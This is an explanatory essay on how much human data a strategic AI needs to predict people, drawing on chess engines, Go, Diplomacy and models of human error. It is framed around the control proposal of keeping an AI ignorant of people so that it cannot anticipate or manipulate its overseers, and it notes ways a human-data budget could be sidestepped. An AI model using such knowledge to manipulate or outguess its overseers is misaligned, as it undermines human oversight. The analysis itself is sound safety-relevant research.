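# How much human data a strategic AI needs to predict people

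## What it means to predict people, and how it is measured

Predicting a person means estimating what that person will do in a given situation, whether or not it is the right thing to do. In chess, for example, the move a player is likely to make can differ from the best move. After the opening moves 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4, White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, beside Black's king, and White threatens to capture it with the queen, which would be checkmate. Black's best move is to push the g-pawn one square, which blocks the queen's path and attacks the queen. A player rated 800, roughly a beginner, may well move a knight to f6 instead, which also attacks the queen but allows the checkmate.

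For decades, researchers built chess programs to find the best move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) instead tried to predict the move a human would play, and then the move a human at a particular skill level would play. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used Maia-2, a neural network that takes a board and a rating and predicts the move a player of that rating would make. They collected more than a million boards on which Maia-2's prediction changes from a blunder to the best move as the rating goes up. Its top prediction was the best move on about 14% of test boards with the rating set below 1200, and on about 89% with the rating set at 1800 to 1999. Jiao and colleagues chose the boards because they show this change, so the figures don't measure how common it is in ordinary play.

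A *human-blind strategist* is a system that learned to play well from rules, search or self-play (playing against copies of itself), with no records of human behaviour. One example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Its neural network starts from random settings and plays itself, with a search procedure looking ahead from each position. The network then learns to predict which moves the search chose and who won. The improved network guides a stronger search, and the cycle repeats. The network outputs a probability for every legal move, but these probabilities are forecasts of what its own search will choose, and its training uses no data on human moves.

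An *imitation-learned policy* is a model trained on records of human behavior to output the probability that a person takes each action. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built one called Maia by training Leela's network design on human chess games instead of self-play games, with 12 million games for each of nine rating bands. They note that 12 million self-play games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength, so the difference between the two systems does not come from a shortage of games.

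The amount of human data a strategic AI needs to predict people matters for proposals to keep an AI ignorant of people, so that it can do technical work without being able to anticipate or manipulate its overseers. If a few thousand recorded decisions are enough for it to predict people well, that ignorance is easily lost, but if it takes billions, a limit on human data might be worth enforcing.

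"Rated 800" refers to the Elo system, which rates playing strength from game results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. For a 200-point gap, this is about 0.76. Beating a much stronger opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), the scale runs from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals, and 2500 is the 99.6th percentile on the chess site Lichess. Ratings from different places aren't comparable, though, because Lichess uses a descendant of Elo and keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, and Leela's developers rate its versions on their own internal scale.

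### Scoring a prediction

Suppose that 100 players of the same rating face Black's problem above. Fifty push the g-pawn, 30 defend with the queen and 20 make the losing knight move. (The numbers are invented, and real players would have other moves too.) Here are three forecasts of what they do:

| | Pawn | Queen | Knight | Top-1 accuracy | Log loss | Perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
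| Model A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.03 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Model B | 90% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 1.55 | 4.71 | 0.52 |
| Even guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.07 |

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of decisions in which the person took the action the model gave the highest probability. Chess researchers call it move-matching accuracy. Models A and B both give the pawn move the highest probability, so each predicts 50 of the 100 players correctly.

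*Log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action taken. For Model B, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for each of the 50 players who pushed the pawn and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 for each of the other 50, which averages to 1.55. *Perplexity* is the exponential of log loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options left. *KL divergence* measures how far the forecast is from the players' actual distribution. It equals the log loss minus the log loss of a perfect forecast, so Model B's is 1.55 − 1.03 = 0.52.

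Model B ties with Model A on accuracy but does worse than an even guess on log loss, because it is far too confident. A strategist that put all its probability on the pawn move would have an infinite log loss as soon as one player did anything else. An engine that outputs only its chosen move can therefore be scored on accuracy, but someone must convert its evaluations into probabilities to get a usable log loss.

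Researchers don't all agree on which measure to use. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejects accuracy because it ignores the probabilities of all actions except the most likely one, and uses likelihood, which ranks models as log loss does. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (2023), d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues accept log loss for training a model but not for judging one. One reason is that a perfect forecast doesn't always get the same score. It scores 1.03 in the table but would score 0 if every player made the same move, so log loss reflects both the model's errors and the variety in the players' moves. KL divergence fixes this problem but fails another of their requirements. They recommend the squared difference between predicted and observed frequencies, summed over the options, which here gives 0 for Model A, 0.245 for Model B and 0.047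 for the even guess.

Their measure and KL divergence both need data from many people in the same situation, which is rare in chess after the opening. Accuracy and perplexity need only one observed move per position, and chess papers mostly report these two. A typical position has around 35 legal moves, according to *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024), so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, with a perplexity near 35. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) improved accuracy by just under 2 percentage points over the best earlier Maia model, and on a separate test set cut perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07. They argue that accuracy alone can hide such gains.

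The results also depend on which positions are tested. Researchers usually drop opening moves, which players have memorised, and moves made with under 30 seconds left, which are erratic.

### Why nobody scores 100%

A model that predicts a single move does best by naming the most common one, so its accuracy on any data set cannot exceed the average share of people who made the most common choice. On the invented board, that limit is 50%. For chess, Tang and colleagues put it "far below 100%" but give no number.

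Part of the variation comes from differences between people, and a model can account for some of this by learning who is playing, or at least how strong they are. The rest comes from the same person choosing differently at different times. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects repeated one earlier choice between options they valued almost equally, and they made the same choice in 70.8% of cases. Choices this close are the hardest test of consistency, so people should repeat clear-cut choices more often.

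In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tried to measure how much of this inconsistency is random. Sixty-five people chose between two slot machines after seeing a few payouts from each. Some minutes later, they unknowingly played each game again with identical payouts. If choices depended only on what people saw, nobody would switch. If a person picked the worse-looking machine by chance with probability *p*, the two choices would differ in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, or 32% when *p* is 0.2. Behaviour fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a fixed response to the payouts, with an interval of 5% to 29%. The remaining 86% is an upper limit on the random share, because it also includes causes the experiment didn't record, such as memories of earlier games.

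Unrecorded causes can substantially affect behavior. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on human games and gave only one of them the clock times. The clock added just 0.73 percentage points of accuracy overall (56.19% against 55.46%), but 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. In a separate test on such positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the network with the clock 11.4%, and the one without it 9.5%. So some of what looks like human randomness is due to information the model lacks, and any ceiling on prediction applies only to a particular set of inputs.

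### Completeness and the baseline-to-best scale

If the ceiling varies from task to task, a raw score is hard to interpret. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed dividing what a model achieves by what is achievable:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error was estimated with a lookup table, which records how people responded to each situation in one part of the data and predicts the same responses to those situations in the rest.

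One of their data sets holds 16,660 choices from 359 small matrix games, in which two players each pick one of three actions at the same time. Guessing at random was wrong 66% of the time. A theory in which people reason a limited number of steps about each other was wrong 49% of the time, and the lookup table was wrong 41% of the time. The theory's completeness is (0.66 − 0.49) / (0.66 − 0.41) = 68%. In another data set, students stated what sure sum they would accept in place of a lottery. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people distort gains, losses and probabilities, had a squared error of 67.38, compared with 103.81 for the naive rule and 65.58 for the lookup table. The theory was therefore 95% complete, even though its error was far from zero.

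These percentages depend on the data as much as on the theory. The same step-by-step theory reached 97% on 175 games in which one action stood out.

The lookup table needs many people per situation (about 46 per game in the first data set), and chess past the opening can't supply them. The best known model has to stand in for the ceiling. For a study of human data the floor should change too. Good play and human play overlap, and a human-blind strategist gets that overlap for free, so the gain from human data starts at the strategist's score. With both substitutions, the measure becomes:

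share of the gap closed = (model − human-blind baseline) / (best known model − human-blind baseline)

All three scores must use the same measure and the same test set. The formula works for both accuracy and losses, because with losses the numerator and denominator both change sign. A value of zero means the predictor does no better than the strategist, and a negative value means it does worse. The lottery result already fits this scale, since its naive rule was the lottery's expected value, which can be computed without knowledge of people. The 68% for matrix games does not fit, because its floor was random guessing.

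The top of the scale is the best published accuracy, which rises as models improve. On the same 884,049 chess positions, it rose from 55.9% for Zhang and colleagues' Allie to 57.1% for Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3. For illustration, if the baseline were 45%, a model with 54% accuracy would have closed 83% of the gap to Allie but only 74% of the gap to Maia-3. The best known model probably falls short of the true ceiling, so the scale tends to overstate how much of the possible improvement a model has achieved.

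Completeness also leaves out the data needed to fit a theory, because it scores the theory after someone has chosen the parameter values that fit best. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this measure fitted completeness and adds a probabilistic version, which is lower for theories that allow many badly fitting parameter values. An older measure, the *equivalent number of observations*, is how many past observations one would have to average to predict as well as the theory does. Fudenberg and colleagues credit it to Erev and others.

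### Three kinds of human data

Human data are records of what people did. The records can be about people in general doing the task, one particular person, or people doing something else.

Allie's 91 million Lichess games are data on how people in general play chess. They support a population model, which predicts how players at a given level will play. A player's rating adds a little information about the individual, since it summarizes that person's past results in one number.

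Data about one person can be used to build a model of that person. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from known chess players who resemble a newcomer and then adjusts to the newcomer's own moves. It is hard to show that such a model has learned about the person and not just about chess players in general. *Amadeus* (2026) has a good test for this, which compares how well a player's own model, a generic model and the models of seven other players predict that player's unseen moves, and repeats this for all eight players. A model has learned something specific to its player only if it predicts that player's moves better than the other players' models do.

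Data from outside the task is mostly text. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model not built to play chess, predicted 53.7% of human moves in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models. It isn't clear how much of that accuracy came from text about people in general, because the training text may have included many chess games. Text also entered Allie less visibly, because Zhang and colleagues started it from the weights of GPT-2, an earlier language model, before training it on chess. A *human-data budget*, meaning a cap on the human data a system may receive in training or use, would miss the text GPT-2 was trained on if it counted only games.

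## How well a strategist with no human data predicts people

Zero on the scale described above is the accuracy of a system that plays well but has no data on people. In chess, that accuracy is fairly high. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured it in 2020 by checking how often existing engines picked the move a person had played.

They sorted Lichess games into nine bins by rating, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players fell in the same bin. They drew 10,000 games from each bin, leaving out the fastest formats. As is usual, they removed opening moves (here the first five by each side) and moves made in time trouble, which left about 500,000 positions per bin.

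They tested two chess engines, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, searches through possible continuations. The release they used scored the resulting positions with rules written by chess experts. They ran 15 versions of it, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search (its depth). They also tested eight versions of Leela, which varied widely in strength. Both engines count as human-blind strategists, although Stockfish's rules contain some human knowledge about good play. The table shows the best result in any bin for some of these versions and for two of the Maia networks.

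| Predictor | Highest accuracy | Rating bin where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, internal rating 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, internal rating 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, internal rating 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, internal rating 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
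| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Stockfish correctly predicted 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on its version and the players' rating. For players rated 1900, Leela, the best strategist, predicted 46.0% without training on any human games, while Maia, the best human-trained network, predicted 52.9%, a gap of 6.9 percentage points. Random guessing would get about 3%, so Leela covered roughly 43 of the 50 points between guessing and Maia.

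### Current engines

Those results are six years old, and engines have become much stronger since. Monroe and colleagues found that a newer network design added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength, and Leela later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Even without search, the new network scored 2374 on their rating scale, compared with 2096 for an older network of about the same size.

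This extra strength doesn't seem to have made Leela's moves more human. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested five recent Leela networks without search on the blitz games used to test Allie. They matched 41.1% to 41.8% of human moves, while Allie matched 56.4%. On the test positions released with Maia, the Leela networks scored about 43% and Allie 57.2%. The largest Leela network, BT4, has twice as many parameters as the smallest but did slightly worse on both sets. These results don't show that Leela has become less human since 2020, because the earlier 46.0% was for its best rating bin and the newer tests mix players of many ratings.

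On the blitz games, the gap between the best Leela network and Allie is 14.6 points, about twice the 2020 figure for 1900-rated players. Much of the increase comes from better human-trained models. The original Maia networks scored 50.8% on these games, which closes 61% of the gap.

Siu and Istead also report the average probability that each network gave to the move the person played. On the blitz games, the self-play network BT4 was well behind Allie on this measure too, at 31% compared with 44%.

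The size of the gap depends heavily on who is playing. These are their results with the first five moves by each side left out:

| Games | BT4 (self-play) | Allie (human games) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, players rated 900–1100 | 33.6% | 48.1% | 14.5 |
| Online, mixed ratings | 40.4% | 54.9% | 14.5 |
| Over the board | 50.7% | 54.5% | 3.8 |

Over-the-board games are mostly tournament games, usually between stronger players with more time to think. BT4 predicts these players almost as well as Allie does. But human data can probably produce better predictions here than Allie's, since one of Siu and Istead's own human-trained models reached 56.9%, 6.2 points above BT4.

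### Where good play and human play overlap

Imagine a strategist that always plays a best move. Its accuracy is the product of two numbers:

accuracy = (share of decisions where the person plays a best move) × (share of those where the strategist picks the same one)

If people played a best move 60% of the time, and the strategist picked the same one in 75% of those cases, its accuracy would be 45%. (These numbers are invented.)

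The first number is high because many chess decisions are easy. A player in check may have only one legal move, and when an opponent captures a piece, recapturing is often the only sensible reply. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after the best and second-best moves, then measured the difference. Both Leela and Maia predicted players' moves more accurately as this difference grew. Stronger players also find the best move more often, which probably explains much of the increase in BT4's accuracy from 33.6% for weak online players to 50.7% for over-the-board play.

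A perfect strategist always predicts a best move, so its prediction is wrong whenever a person makes a mistake. Real engines aren't perfect, so they sometimes make the same mistake as the person. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that accuracy tended to fall as the human move got worse, and that every Maia network almost always predicted moves more accurately than every Leela version, including on large blunders. This matters for the worry that an AI could exploit people, because it would most need to foresee their mistakes.

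The second number falls below 100% when several moves are equally good. If two moves are equally strong and 80% of players choose the first out of habit, a human-trained model can learn this and be right 80% of the time. A strategist has no reason to favour either move, so over many positions like this it will be right about half the time. Such ties seem to be common. Monroe and colleagues note that even a network trained to predict Leela's moves can't get close to 100%, partly because some positions have several best moves. In the 2020 tests, the strongest Leela version and the deepest Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions, about as often as that Leela version matched 1900-rated players. Some of those disagreements must be errors by one of the engines, but two strong players can clearly differ a lot.

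Habit is strongest in the opening. When Siu and Istead included each side's first five moves in the over-the-board games, BT4 fell from 50.7% to 47.7% and Allie rose from 54.5% to 55.7%, which widened the gap from 3.8 to 8.0 points. But in the online games with mixed ratings, including the opening barely changed the gap.

Go provides an older example. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The system started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves from human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but the self-play system played better and beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

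During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. So more self-play can make a system play less like people in some situations, even as it finds more of the good moves that people also find.

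Predicting mistakes and breaking ties between good moves don't fully explain what human data adds. Maia's lead over Leela in predicting human moves was about the same in positions with one clearly best move as in positions with several good ones. If human data only helped to break ties, the lead should have shrunk when one move stood out. Maia may also have learned which strong moves people tend to overlook, but the 2020 tests don't separate these explanations.

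### Why weakening the engine doesn't work

A strong chess engine may play too well to predict a weak player, and weakening the engine might not solve this. Chess sites weaken engines to give people opponents they can beat. Lichess, for example, offered eight levels of computer opponent, each with a different limit on search depth. An engine weakened in this way can win and lose about as often as a person of a given rating, but it might still choose very different moves.

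Every depth-limited version of Stockfish that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested predicted strong players better than weak ones. The depth-15 version was 5 points more accurate for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100. Accuracy didn't change steadily with depth, since depth 1 did better than depth 5 but worse than depth 15. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost identical accuracy despite clear differences in playing strength. At almost every player level, including fairly weak ones, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions.

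Another way to weaken Leela is to use a version from early in its training. The weakest versions did predict 1100-rated players better than 1900-rated players, but they predicted everyone badly, with a best score of 26.3% for the version rated 1000. A stronger version, rated 2700 on Leela's internal scale, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia network, by contrast, was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, and less accurate for players further above or below it.

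The likely reason is that there are many ways to play badly, and people use only some of them. A depth-limited engine examines the next few moves carefully but nothing beyond them. A beginner might overlook a threat one move away but still remember a long opening sequence. To imitate the beginner, an engine would need to make the same mistakes, and lowering its search depth doesn't select for those mistakes.

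Self-play systems also learn things in a different order from people. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner, according to Silver and colleagues. But it was slow to learn ladders, one of the first things people learn in Go. Ladders are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. A version from the middle of training could therefore have advanced skills that a beginner lacks, yet lack something most beginners know.

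### When good play depends on convention

Diplomacy has seven players, each of whom controls armies and fleets on a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret, and the orders then take effect at the same time. Chess and Go have two players with opposed interests, but in Diplomacy one player's unit can support another's attack, so players gain a lot from cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to work out each other's intentions from the orders alone.

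*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues found that DORA's top choice matched only 29.1% of the orders that people gave to their units. A related agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, used human games as well as self-play and matched 37.8%. Jacob and colleagues considered both results poor, so some human data at the start of training doesn't guarantee good predictions at the end.

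The 29.1% can't be compared directly with the chess figures, because an order to one unit is a different kind of decision from a chess move. But DORA's results as a player also suggest that it is further from human play than a chess engine is. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA was superhuman without any human data. In the full game, a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents built from human data, and a single agent built from human data lost badly to six copies of DORA.

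A two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a well-defined best way to play, whoever the opponent is. Self-play moves towards it, and so do people as they improve, which is why the moves of self-trained programs and people overlap so much. But in a game like Diplomacy, the best order depends on what the other players will do. A group can have many stable ways to play, each of which works as long as everyone follows it.

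For example, driving on the left works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. Cars that learned only from each other would settle on one side, but nothing in their training would indicate which side people use. If they settled on the wrong one, they could drive very well among themselves and still mispredict every human driver. More self-play wouldn't help, because they would already be doing well with each other.

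*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* draws a similar conclusion about DORA, that the full game may have a wide range of stable solutions, some very different from human conventions. Self-play produced superhuman play in six-player poker, so having more than two players isn't enough to cause this problem. The difference may be that poker players have much less to gain from cooperating. Where cooperation matters, a strategist can work out from the rules which conventions would succeed, but it needs some information about people to know which one they follow.

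## Fitting a few parameters of human error

A human-blind strategist has no data on people, but it can estimate how good each option is. The simplest way to make it predict people is to keep those estimates and add one or a few parameters that describe human error. Fitting these parameters often takes only a few dozen or a few hundred human choices.

### Noisy choice

The most common rule of this kind is the *logit rule*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of each option *a* proportional to exp(β × value of *a*):

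P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b)), summing over all options *b*

The rationality parameter β sets how sharply people respond to differences in value. With β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β rises, people choose the best option more often, and large mistakes become rare faster than small ones. If two options differ by one unit of value, a person picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 88% of the time when β = 2.

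The usual estimate of β is the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the true β is 1 and every choice is between two options one unit apart, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.45 after 25 choices, 0.23 after 100 and 0.11 after 400. The formula is 1 / (d√(n·p(1 − p))), where *d* is the gap in value, *p* is the chance of a correct choice and *n* is the number of choices. After 100 choices, the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.56 to 1.44, which puts the predicted share of correct choices between 64% and 81%.

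Some choices reveal more about β than others. A choice between two options of equal value reveals nothing, because people split evenly whatever β is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) therefore lists distinct expected payoffs as a condition for estimating β. Very easy choices also reveal little, since almost everyone gets them right. When β is 1, the most informative gap in value between the options is about 2.4 units, and one choice at that gap gives about as much information as 2.2 choices at a gap of one unit.

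β also depends on the units of value. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. This causes trouble when the observer doesn't know what people want, because their choices reveal only how large the values are compared with the noise. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gets around this by fixing the overall scale of the values in advance and then estimating values and noise together. The error still shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data.

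Fitting a single β closes none of the accuracy gap described earlier. The logit rule ranks options by value, so its most probable option is always the strategist's own first choice. Fitting β does improve log loss. Fitting it to Leela's evaluations, for example, might give blunders a realistic probability on average. In the two-option example, an even guess has a log loss of 0.69, and the logit rule with the right β lowers it to 0.58.

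### When other people's mistakes matter

In a game, the value of an option depends on what other people do, including their mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended noisy choice to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone chooses noisily, based on values that account for everyone else's noise.

For example, suppose that commuters choose between a train, worth 0.5 to each of them, and a road, worth 1.25 minus the share of commuters who take it. If everyone chose perfectly, 75% would drive, because at that point the two are equally good. With the logit rule, the share of drivers *p* has to satisfy

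p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(0.75 − p)))

The solution is 55% when β = 1, 62% when β = 4 and 71% when β = 20. Noise pushes people towards an even split, but each person who leaves the road makes it more attractive to the others, so some of them return.

As the noise vanishes, the prediction approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games this process also selects one equilibrium when there are several. The selection depends only on the payoffs, so it doesn't solve the problem of conventions in games like Diplomacy. If driving on the left and driving on the right have equal payoffs, for example, you can't tell from β which side people use.

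*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) uses a more general form of the logit rule, which multiplies exp(β × value) by the probability from some starting policy. A uniform starting policy gives the logit rule, and one that comes from human data gives the anchored search described later.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the theory in its most general form can fit any behaviour in any such game, so no data could contradict it. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that this requires errors that systematically favour some options over others. If errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the better of two options must attract at least half of the choices. The theory is then testable, but only under the assumption that human errors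 have no systematic bias.

### Counting steps of reasoning

People also make mistakes because they misjudge each other. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one assumption. In their model, a player who reasons *k* steps ahead responds to a mixture of all the lower steps, in their true proportions. The share of people at each step follows a Poisson distribution:

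f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The only free parameter is τ, the average number of reasoning steps. With τ = 1.5, 22% of people choose at random, 33% reason one step, 25% two steps, 13% three steps and 7% four or more.

In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, random players average 50 and one-step players pick 33. Two-step players expect an average of 40 and pick 27, and three-step players pick 24. The model's overall average is just over 33. Camerer and colleagues report that real groups usually average between 20 and 35.

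The cognitive hierarchy model can predict that people will favour a losing option, which a single β applied to fixed values cannot. It can also explain why some people miss an inference that others make. In one experiment, the first player had an option that was best whatever the second player did. The second player's best reply was L, but a one-step reasoner, who expects the first player to choose at random, would choose R. In the experiment, 36% of second players chose R, compared with predictions of 0% from equilibrium theory and 45% from the cognitive hierarchy model.

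Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately in 60 games. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. They also estimated τ on four sets of games and predicted a fifth, rotating through all five sets. Their predictions had a smaller squared error than the equilibrium predictions for every set, although the difference was tiny in market-entry games (0.0046 against 0.0049), where equilibrium already works well.

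The estimates varied with who was playing. In the number-guessing game, τ was close to zero for students at a community college, 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 3.0 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. With 50 or more people, a 90% interval was about one step wide, so a few dozen people are enough to distinguish the executives from the game theorists, but not from high-school students, whose τ was 1.6.

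For a new game, Camerer and colleagues recommend using a value of 1.5. *General Social Agents* (2025) did so for 1,500 games on which no human data existed. The number summarises thousands of human decisions but fits in a single sentence, so a limit on human data that counts recorded games or choices would not cover it. A strategist could compute everything else in the model from the rules of the game.

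A system can also do most of the computation before it observes anyone. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), a robot that shares control with a person starts with a separate policy for each of five levels of reasoning. It then needs the person's actions only to estimate which of the five fits best.

### Why small models learn fast and then stop

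The cost of estimating parameters from limited data follows a simple rule. Suppose that a model has the right form and one unknown parameter. Near the true value, the extra log loss from a wrong estimate is about ½ × *I* × (error)², where *I* is the information about the parameter in one observation. After *n* observations, the average squared error is about 1/(*nI*). Multiplying the two cancels *I* and leaves 1/(2*n*). With *k* parameters, the average cost is

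extra log loss ≈ k / (2n)

in nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, call this a universal law, because it holds whatever the structure of the model, as long as the model is regular and the parameters are those that make the data most probable. In the two-option example, estimating β from 100 choices adds about 0.005 to a loss of 0.58. Although the estimate of β is still rough, the predictions are already close to the best that the logit rule can give.

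No simple model of people has exactly the right form, so some error, called the *misspecification floor*, remains however much data the model gets. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) gives the corresponding rule for this case, with an effective number of parameters in place of *k*. To a first approximation, the total extra loss is the floor plus *k*/(2*n*).

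Suppose that a small model has one parameter and a floor of 0.02 nats, and that a large model has 101 parameters and no floor. (The numbers are invented.) Their extra losses would be:

| Human choices | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.021 | 0.101 |
| 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 25,000 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The small model is better up to 2,500 choices, though it barely improves after 500. In general, the curves cross when *n* equals the difference in the number of parameters divided by twice the difference in floors. The closer the small model is to the truth, the more human data the large one needs to overtake it. The rule breaks down when parameters outnumber observations, as they often do in neural networks, so it can't predict exactly where a real network will overtake a small model.

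*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a comparison of logistic regression, a simple model, with decision trees, which are more flexible. Their learning curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases, with the simple model ahead on small samples. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) found that such crossings make it much harder to pick the best model from early results. A flexible model could therefore look harmless in a test on a small amount of human data but predict people well with more data.

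With too little data, it can even be hard to tell how good a flexible model is. *ElementaryNet* (2025) trained networks to predict choices in small matrix games, and the losses depended heavily on how the games were split between the training and test sets.

*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) gives an idea of how high a model's error floor can be. It compared a standard model of people's choices in a slot-machine task, which has only a few parameters, with seven kinds of neural network. The small model had a log loss of 0.543, compared with 0.426 to 0.477 for the networks and 0.693 for a coin flip. The small model treated some regular patterns in people's choices as noise because it could not represent them, so more data would not have helped.

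### Errors that are not random

Many researchers object to noise models because human errors are often systematic, meaning that a person repeats the same errors and other people make them too. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes the slightly longer route A four days in a row. The standard rule treats each day's choice as independent, so the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, while almost anyone would predict route A.

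One reply is to let β vary with the situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function of the state, so a person can be careful in some states and careless in others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to training language models on people's choices between two answers, giving less weight to choices that are probably biased. This makes the noise more realistic, but as long as β is positive, the better option must still be more likely, so the model can identify where people err without predicting which error they make.

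*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead models a limit on the thinking that comes before the choice. For example, a person in a maze might walk to their preferred exit when the route is easy to find, but settle for another exit when finding the route takes a longer search, even though the walk to the preferred one is no longer than before. The logit rule can't explain this difference, because the values are the same in both cases, but a limit on how far the person looks ahead can.

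One model gives each person or group a distribution over *inference budgets*, the number of steps a search or reasoning procedure runs before the person acts. The model runs the procedure once up to the largest budget and records the choice probabilities at every step. It then fits the budget distribution that makes the observed choices most probable.

They tested it in three settings:

- In mazes, they simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of the next actions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. The agents followed the budget model's own rules, however, so the test favoured it.
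- In a game where one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the data covered 46,994 rounds between people. With players grouped by skill, the two models were practically tied at predicting the target colour (84.0% against 83.9%), and a model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%.
- In chess, a network trained on human moves predicted 42.1% of moves. Adding a fixed amount of search raised this to 43.6%, and fitting search budgets to players of different ratings raised it to 44.2%.

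The chess result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that limiting Stockfish's search depth doesn't make it more human. The difference is probably that this search started from a network that had already learned which moves people consider. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas fitted the budgets on about 75,000 moves but trained the network on about 6 million. The fitted budgets added only about half a percentage point over fixed search, so most of the accuracy came from the larger data set. As expected, the budgets were larger for stronger players and slower games.

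Like limited thinking time, limited memory could produce systematic errors, by leading people to act on outdated or incomplete beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory.

### Learning habits within minutes

Laidlaw and Dragan applied the Boltzmann formula to whole policies rather than single actions. A *policy* specifies what a person would do in every situation. In the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, the probability of each policy is proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). They assume that a person draws one policy and sticks with it. Past actions are then informative because they rule out policies that would have led to different actions.

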